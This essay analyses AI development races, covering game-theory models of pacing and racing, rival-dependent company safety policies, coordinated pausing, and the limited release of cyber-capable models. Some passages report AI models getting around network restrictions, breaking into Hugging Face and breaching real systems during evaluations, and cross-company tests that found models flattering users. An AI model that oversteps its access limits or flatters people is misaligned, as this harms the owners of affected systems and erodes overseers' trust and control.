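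Pacing is an equilibrium whenever the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same cutoff as in the joint comparison. Below that cutoff, a developer that starts racing from the threshold earns at least the racing value whatever its rival does, because the rival can never get ahead of it. The racing value is then higher than the value of pacing, so either developer would start racing.

Racing has a different cutoff. Consider a developer that is ahead, on the threshold, with a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g for a short time, it avoids the hazard λ, but its own profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. The rival does not slow down in return, so the leader gets none of the β back. It therefore keeps racing unless λ is above (1 − g)α. This gives three regions:

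- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not.

The joint comparison depends only on the difference between α and β, but the equilibria also depend on their individual values. The next table keeps α − β at 0.10 and g at 0.5.

| | Weak rivalry (α = 0.12, β = 0.02) | Strong rivalry (α = 0.30, β = 0.20) |
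|---|---|---|
| Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Racing stops being an equilibrium above | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Equilibria at a hazard of 0.02 | Racing | Racing |
| Equilibria at a hazard of 0.10 | Pacing | Both |

At a hazard of 0.10, pacing is worth 10 and racing 6.7 in either column. Yet with strong rivalry, two developers that each expect the other to race will both race, and lose a third of the value they could have had. An agreement could help them even without penalties, by giving each a reason to expect the other to pace. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over release dates, what each developer expected of the other made no difference.

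A small difference in payoffs can prevent a slowdown. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer with a slight lead can either race immediately or slow down until its rival catches up and then race again. Racing immediately would earn it 0.3448 per unit of initial profit, and slowing down first would earn it 0.3396. Slowing down would be the better choice if the rival joined it in pacing after catching up.

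In the third region, the theorem rules out only a plan of racing in every position, including when one developer is ahead. Two developers that are tied may still be stuck racing. If one slows down while the other races, the hazard depends only on the racer, so the cautious developer loses profit without making anyone safer. For this reason, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard when the paper considers hidden models and uses a weaker definition of equilibrium.

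### The shared risk as a spillover

A developer that speeds up harms its rival in two ways. With strong rivalry, moving from speed 0.5 to speed 1 slows the growth of the rival's profit by β(1 − g), or 10 percentage points a year. It also exposes the rival to the hazard λ, which at 0.10 lowers the value of the rival's future profit as much as adding 10 percentage points to the discount rate.

The lost business may benefit someone else, such as customers who get a better model, but nobody gains from the added hazard. The rival cannot reduce the hazard by being careful, because it depends only on the more capable developer's distance from the threshold.

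The shared hazard is also the only reason restraint benefits the developers. Without it, racing would be worth 20 and pacing 10, so no agreement to slow down could serve both developers' interests. The same would be true if the danger threatened only the public.

### Threats, taking turns and the limit on disaster risk

Developers can also respond to their rivals' past actions. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing. Both developers pace until one breaks away, after which both race forever. The threat to race is credible because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. This result holds for a wide range of profit functions, not only the exponential one.

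However, the safe path is not always the most profitable agreement. With strong rivalry and a hazard of 0.10, the developers could take turns, one racing while the other waits. During its turn, a developer's profit grows at 30% a year, while discounting and the hazard together reduce the value of that profit at 25% a year. Under the paper's construction, each developer earns more than 20, at least twice the value of pacing, but the one racing pushes capability above the safety threshold.

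Such an arrangement would be hard to keep up. With these numbers, each turn lasts at least twice as long as the one before, and the gains depend on profit continuing to grow exponentially with capability. But it shows that developers who can coordinate might use that ability to increase the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium, including those that involve threats or taking turns. A developer can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's interest in avoiding a disaster. A path so dangerous that the two developers could not both get at least this payoff cannot be an equilibrium. The result requires r above α and g above one half.

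The limit can be very loose. If pausing guarantees a developer no more than racing does, the limit equals the probability of disaster in an all-out race. With weak rivalry, g = 0.6 and a hazard of 0.10, this makes the limit 63% over ten years, even though the hazard is twice the level at which the racing plan stops being an equilibrium.

In the paper's stronger result for low hazards, developers that discount the future heavily enough race forever in every equilibrium if they start level on the threshold. With g back at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.02, the example meets the discounting condition under weak rivalry but not under strong rivalry, though permanent pacing is still impossible under strong rivalry.

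### Capability that rivals cannot see

A developer can retaliate only after it notices the breach. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival cannot see the model, which brings neither profit nor risk. A developer that secretly races for L years gains a lead of L(1 − g). If both then race at full speed, the rival never closes the gap.

With a constant hazard, secret racing is worth

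B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first part covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. With strong rivalry and a hazard of 0.06, secret racing is worth 9.5 if the lag is six months and 10.9 if it is two years. Pacing is worth 10, so it is an equilibrium with the six-month lag but not with the two-year lag. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

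| Hazard per year (strong rivalry) | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

When rivalry is weak, a hazard of 0.055 allows a lag of 6.8 years instead of six months, because a lead over the rival adds less profit. Close observation therefore matters most to developers whose products compete strongly and whose shared danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down. An evaluator inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment.

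An agreement on release timing could make an agreement on pacing harder to sustain. If developers hold finished models back for longer, each has more time to build a lead that its rival cannot see. To offset this, they would need to disclose more about their internal capability.

The assumption that undeployed models bring neither profit nor risk probably understates the danger of hidden work. A developer can use an internal model to speed up its own research, so a secret lead could grow faster than L(1 − g). An internal model could also cause an accident before any customer had access to it.

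The tolerable lag may also shrink during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh keep the top speed fixed at 1, whereas Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets computing power double every six months while two countries hold back development. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it. Deterring a secret advance requires more and more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation.

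That point comes after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the dates are only illustrative. But developers that kept adding chips during a pause would face the same problem.

Faster detection does not always help when developers doubt each other's motives. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster detection can then eliminate the early-stopping equilibrium, because each firm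 loses less by waiting to see its rival stop first. Speeding up detection further restores that equilibrium.

### More than two developers

The effect of a third developer depends on whether it adds to the rivalry each developer faces or only takes over part of it. If every rival's progress lowers a developer's profit at the same rate β, a third developer lowers the cutoff for joint pacing to (1 − g)(α − 2β), because each developer now loses more business in a race. The cutoff for racing stays at (1 − g)α. With weak rivalry and g = 0.5, both outcomes are possible at hazards from 0.04 to 0.06, instead of 0.05 to 0.06. If the third developer only takes over part of the existing rivalry, neither cutoff changes.

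A developer that refuses to join matters more than the number of members. While it is behind, the members can pace without losing the benefit, and they can pause to let it catch up. Once it has caught up, the agreement survives only if it starts pacing too. If it races instead, the members' restraint no longer reduces the hazard.

*Racing to Ruin* has a more hopeful result for larger groups. The limit on how far two firms will push the technology applies to any number of firms, provided every firm sees immediately when another stops. Each firm knows that if it stops, the remaining firms will stop in turn. The argument relies on every firm being rational and knowing that the others are.

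*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models any number of developers and is less hopeful, concluding that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. In its main example, racing developers delay only while an extra month is worth at least 8.3%, whereas coordinated developers keep delaying until it is worth no more than the discount rate.

### Safety progress that depends on the developers

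In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate, g, whatever the developers do. A higher g favours pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the value of pacing from 10 to 12.5 and reduces the lower cutoff from 0.05 to 0.03. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is close to 1. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a g that high keeps that distance, and so the hazard, small.

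Developers that slow down could move researchers and computing power to safety, as Anthropic reportedly did. In that case g would rise during a slowdown, and pacing would be worth more than the model predicts. If researchers need stronger models to make progress on safety, g could fall instead. At a g of 0.2, pacing would be worth only 7.7.

The model also leaves out who pays for the safety work, which would protect a rival as much as the developer that did it.

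More safety work is not a substitute for a limit on speed either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models developers that each devote a quarter of their computing power to safety. If they still race, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The risk is 4% under a common rule that also limits their capability research. These figures also describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

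### A danger that nobody can measure

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the developers know exactly how the hazard depends on capability. Uncertainty about this would make racing more attractive, even if the average hazard stayed the same. Suppose the hazard is either zero or 0.20, with equal probability. Racing is worth 20 in the first case and 4 in the second, an average of 12. The developers would pace if they knew the hazard was 0.10, but they prefer to race when 0.10 is only the average, because most of the value of racing comes from the possibility that the hazard is zero.

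Disagreement about the hazard has a similar effect. A developer that believes the hazard is 0.02 expects 14.3 from racing and 10 from pacing, so it will race whatever its rival believes. An agreement among profit-maximising developers therefore has to be acceptable to the most optimistic of them. Shared testing could help if it brought their estimates closer together, but it might also persuade all of them that the danger is too small to justify slowing down.

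Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides, either. Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. In the paper's example, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power goes to safety. Development may last at most 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

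### Outsiders and users

The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. At a hazard of 0.02, both race and together gain 8.6 more than they would by pacing. If a disaster would also do the public harm H, measured in units of one developer's current annual profit, the expected harm from racing, discounted at the same rate, is H × 0.02/0.17. This exceeds the developers' gain once H is above about 73. The hazard in the region with only racing may therefore still be too high for the public, because a small annual risk of a very large harm can justify a slowdown that neither developer wants.

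Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took account of losses to society. In the model, firms earn no further profits after a disaster, so suing them then would not achieve this, and a charge would have to come earlier. At a hazard of 0.02, taking 30% of each developer's profit while its models were above the threshold would reduce the value of joint racing to 10, the same as pacing.

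The model does not include users, prices or consumer surplus. A developer's profit may fall when its rival improves because customers leave, or because it has to cut its price to keep them. Users gain from the price cut, but β does not distinguish the two cases. The formula also does not show whether developers that pace together would compete less on price.

Suppose users' surplus grows at rate u as the best available model improves, and a disaster ends it. Users then prefer pacing only if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)u. If u is 0.16 and λ is 0.07, pacing is worth 10 to each developer and racing is worth 8.3. For users, pacing is worth 14.3 per unit of current surplus and racing is worth 16.7. The developers would therefore agree to a slowdown that leaves users worse off. If u were below 0.10, users could want a slowdown that the developers refused.

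Gan's model of risk ceilings includes customers, who receive more valuable services as models improve and developers devote more computing power to serving them. One policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and the value of services over five years by 13%. Over two years, it eliminates all of that value, because the computing power goes to safety research first. If safety research is as productive as assumed, another policy keeps both promises and reduces the value of services by only 4.1% over five years. These figures would equal the percentage loss in consumer surplus only if prices were the same share of the services' value with and without the slowdown.

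## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Developers can coordinate without promising each other anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers slow down because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. A developer that publishes its safety policy tells its rivals in advance what it will do, and some policies now depend partly on what those rivals do.

### From joint pledges to separate policies

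Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for safety research and information sharing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publishing policies on severe AI risks, with each company choosing its own thresholds. Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

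A California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal duties in separate documents, so the clauses about rivals are in voluntary policies that the companies can rewrite.

### What the policies have in common

Most of the twelve policies METR reviewed follow the same sequence. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests whether its models reach it. If one does, the developer must add safeguards against misuse and theft, and many policies also require it to stop if the safeguards are inadequate. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

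| Element | Policies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Companies may use the same terms but apply different standards. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Two developers could test equally capable models and disagree about whether the models had crossed a threshold.

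OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, because of its hacking ability.

### Anthropic's conditions for holding back

METR's count of policies with halting conditions includes one that Anthropic replaced two months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whether or not rivals made a similar one, although Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if they didn't.

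Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

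The new policy's main promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, defines these as models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have probably contributed to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Once a model meets this definition, Anthropic's commitments depend on its position in the race.

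| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay if necessary |
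| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row covers the most dangerous kind of race. It may also be the most likely, because developers cannot see each other's unreleased models and so will rarely have clear evidence of a lead. The second row's condition is hard to meet because it requires good evidence about every close competitor. If each competitor had an independent 80% chance of providing it, the condition would hold 64% of the time with two competitors and 41% with four.

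Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it greatly reduces a major risk and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This resembles what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

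Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in any other situation. In the July text, it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is weaker than the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The policy may change again. In October, Anthropic planned a framework on the pace of development for 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

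### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

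OpenAI's clause concerns lowering a standard, while Anthropic's commitments concern when to delay or strengthen one. A release, which everyone can see, triggers OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic has to judge what competitors may soon develop. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It notes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones, and that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether they do.

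OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, a rival without such monitoring could do a fifth more work on the same chips.

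### Two developers with conditional policies

Suppose developers A and B each choose between strong and weak safeguards every quarter. Weak safeguards are cheaper and allow earlier releases. The table gives illustrative quarterly profits, with A's first.

| | B uses strong safeguards | B uses weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses strong safeguards** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A uses weak safeguards** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

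If A promises to use strong safeguards whatever happens, B can weaken its own and earn 7 every quarter instead of 5. With each quarter's profit worth 10% less than the previous quarter's, B's total is 70 instead of 50.

Now suppose A uses strong safeguards until it discovers that B has weakened its own, then switches permanently to weak ones. If B weakens its safeguards, it earns 7 until A reacts and 3 from then on.

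| Time A takes to react | Value to B of weakening | Value to B of staying strong |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 34.0 | 50 |
| Four quarters | 43.8 | 50 |
| Six quarters | 48.7 | 50 |
| Eight quarters | 52.8 | 50 |
| Never | 70.0 | 50 |

B does better by keeping strong safeguards as long as A would respond to any weakening within six quarters. A's threat to weaken its own safeguards is credible because, once B has weakened, A earns 3 by doing the same and 2 by not. If both developers publish this policy, each gives the other a reason to keep its safeguards strong. Anthropic's old pledge, taken at face value, gave rivals no such reason.

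But under the same policies, one breach can lower both companies' standards, and so can a mistaken belief that a breach has occurred. Suppose B never weakens its safeguards, but each quarter A has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that B has. A then has a 46% chance of abandoning strong safeguards within three years. If it does, B will do the same, and each will earn 3 instead of 5.

OpenAI's conditions would make such a collapse less likely. The company has to confirm the change before it acts, and a public announcement gives a wrongly accused rival a chance to correct the record. The conditions also slow the company's response, which weakens the deterrent. A policy that restored strong safeguards once the rival restored its own would keep a mistake from becoming permanent.

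Conditional policies may also never lead to stronger safeguards, because two developers that start with weak ones could each wait for evidence that the other has strengthened its own first.

A third company can lead A and B to weaken their safeguards even if both follow their policies. Suppose A and B have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and C releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, A and B could both drop to just above 4 if they judged that this would not meaningfully increase the risk. The clause requires them to remain better than C, so C's standard determines how far they can drop.

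### Does a second weak model add to the danger?

Whether A can reasonably weaken its safeguards to match B's depends on how much extra harm this would do. Suppose each weakly protected model has a 2% chance per quarter of causing a serious accident. If the accidents are independent, A's decision raises the chance of at least one per quarter from 2% to almost 4%. But if the harm comes from attackers who would all use B's model anyway, A's decision adds no risk.

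Whether a rival's carelessness weakens the case for a safeguard depends on the danger. Once anyone can obtain weapons instructions from a rival's model, a developer's filter on its own model protects fewer people. But a model that might sabotage its own developer's research is a separate danger at each company, so a rival's carelessness is no reason for a developer to monitor its own model less. A clause that let a developer relax only the safeguards on capabilities a rival's model had already made widely available would therefore do less damage than one covering all its safeguards. OpenAI's clause requires it to consider the overall risk, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself and profits if it decides it can relax its safeguards.

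Anthropic also argues that a developer that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research. That may be true of research that needs the strongest models. It is a weaker reason to relax safeguards on products, unless revenue from those products pays for the research.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed work without waiting for rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused for 11 days in September after one of its models got around network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November safety statement. In Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay proactive, and significant given the fierce competition.

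Anthropic seems to have gone further than its policy required, since a company facing fierce competition is unlikely to have a clear lead. The conditional commitments have so far acted as a minimum. However, delays of a few weeks are only a mild test, and neither company has yet had to decide what to do about a careless rival with a lasting lead.

### What developers tell each other

A conditional policy works only if developers know something about each other's models and safeguards. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why companies withhold safety work, notes that the capabilities of concern include the ability to act autonomously.

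A vulnerability, such as a way of getting past a model's safeguards, might also work on competitors' models. If so, one developer's discovery protects the others' users almost as much as its own, with little extra work. But the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer, so a member could learn that a rival had found a dangerous capability without learning how the rival dealt with it. The public also does not know how binding the agreement is.

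Companies have commercial reasons to keep safety methods to themselves. A developer may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or expect an advantage if regulation tightens. It may also withhold a safeguard it finds too expensive to use, because critics would ask why it hadn't adopted the safeguard. Other reasons are innocent, such as the time it takes to write up research and the risk of helping attackers.

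Evidence on how much research developers withhold is limited. The essay cites a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, and a current researcher there, who said that most of its work on extreme risks was published. It also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In a study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive asset. The essay's author considers parts of the argument speculative.

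### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and both published the results in August. To allow the tests, each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards.

Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

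OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over conflicting user messages, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined fewer but gave more wrong answers.

The comparison was inexact because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. But a rival can find problems that a developer's own tests miss, and has little reason to overlook them. Publication also gave other developers and users the findings for free. Because the two companies tested models already on sale, they revealed little about future products, so the exercise carried less competitive risk than sharing release plans.

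For the same reason, it was of limited use for checking a conditional policy. To check whether a rival is keeping to a standard, a developer needs information about models before release. Outside evaluators may be better placed to provide it. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's access includes some unreleased models, and METR's work covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. An evaluator could confirm that a safeguard was in place without telling rivals how the model worked.

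### Pausing together after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test, all developers pause related work. By December 2026, developers were separately carrying out parts of this proposal.

| Step | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Widespread, but with different tests and thresholds |
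| 2. The developer of a model that fails pauses certain work | Partly: some policies require it, and OpenAI has done it |
| 3. It notifies other developers, and they pause related work | The Forum's agreement covers notification, but there is no known duty to pause |
| 4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers add precautions | Each developer does this mainly for its own models |
| 5. Work resumes only when models meet safety thresholds | Each developer sets its own conditions |

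A warning can be useful even if no other developer pauses. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reported that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal. The two companies had a similar problem, though OpenAI's disclosure may not have led Anthropic to find its own.

If rivals build models in similar ways, a dangerous ability in one model is evidence that the others may have it too. This is also the best answer to the complaint that the scheme punishes careful developers for someone else's failure. The pause covers only related work, and a developer that could show its own models lacked the ability would have a good case for an exemption.

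Honest reporting is harder to secure. In the two-developer example, a company that strengthens its safeguards alone earns 2, while both earn 5 if they act together. Similarly, a company loses less by admitting a failed test if its rivals pause too. But a leading developer would still be tempted to hide a failure, because a pause gives others time to catch up. A company that was behind might even welcome a pause, and report a doubtful result to stop the leader.

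Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in how they deal with such incentives. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance on the conditions for pausing. In the third, a single auditor tests every participant's models, so that no company decides whether its own model has failed. In the fourth, a law requires both the tests and the pauses. METR has worked with several developers, but none is known to have agreed to pause because a rival's model failed METR's tests.

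The legal version would also bind companies that refused to join, at least within one country. Without it, an outsider could keep working while the members paused, and the members would face the same choice as A and B after C's release. Alaga and Schuett consider coordinated pausing promising, but they single out antitrust law as an obstacle because a joint pause by competitors can look like an agreement to restrict output. Developers that each follow a published policy make no explicit promise to one another, but they can't be sure their rivals will stop when they do. A planned standards authority might provide that assurance if it set common tests and decided when work could resume.

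## Limited release of models with dangerous cyber skills

Anthropic and OpenAI also acted separately in 2026 when they held back AI models because the models could damage other people's computers. Their decisions are the best evidence so far on whether holding back models benefits developers and users, although an agreement between the two companies might have had different effects.

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to steal data or shut a system down. A model that finds them can help software owners repair them or help attackers exploit them. A limited release is meant to give owners access to the model first, so they can repair flaws before attackers can use it.

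### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws.

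Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

Access changed several times during the year, and Anthropic did not make all of the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided |
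|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more qualify, in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
| June | Customers lose access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, through an export-control directive |
| Later | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back | US government |
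| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |
| By December | Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, so that Anthropic can sell its other abilities to everyone. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that the Trump administration was still debating how to release the two. Any losses to customers in those weeks resulted from government policy, so they are not evidence about voluntary restraint.

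Anthropic acted alone in holding back Mythos Preview. Its partners agreed to share information and good practice as far as they could. Some of them, such as Google, also develop frontier models, but the launch terms did not call for any partner to delay its own models. The partners cooperated on repairing software, and the AI developers among them remained free to compete on capability.

### What the partners found and what maintainers repaired

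In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

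The record for open-source software is more complete. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found since November 2025. The figures below are as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms had confirmed | 6,009 |
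| Flaws reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers were known to have patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Roughly two months earlier the dashboard had shown 421 patches, so they were adding about 100 a month. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch the rest. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are false alarms and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But users aren't protected until they install the patches.

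Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The $4 million in donations is less than $800 for each flaw reported, so much of the burden of handling the reports fell on people who had not asked for them. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs held open-source projects back more than a lack of access to the strongest model.

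Critics doubted the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the dangerous flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own ledger of individual findings. When the dashboard showed 421 patches, the ledger listed 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

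Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison. It gives good reason to discount Anthropic's counts of serious flaws, but does not undermine the finding, which Garrity accepts, that the models find real flaws faster than people can fix them.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders keep their head start until attackers can get a similar model without effective safeguards. This could happen if the developer opens up its own model or another company releases a comparable one. After that, continued restraint by the first developer protects hardly anybody.

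Open-weight models, which users can download, matter most here because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can never withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far these models trailed closed ones. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and then had it attack simulated company networks from start to finish.

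GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and got about as far on the networks as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Seven months looks too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the second model AISI tested, which did worse on the main network than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

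Newer measurements fall within AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on an index of cyber skills from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index and AISI's tests measure different things, so Barry's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Adding the lag to Mythos Preview's launch date gives a rough estimate of when an open-weight model should match it.

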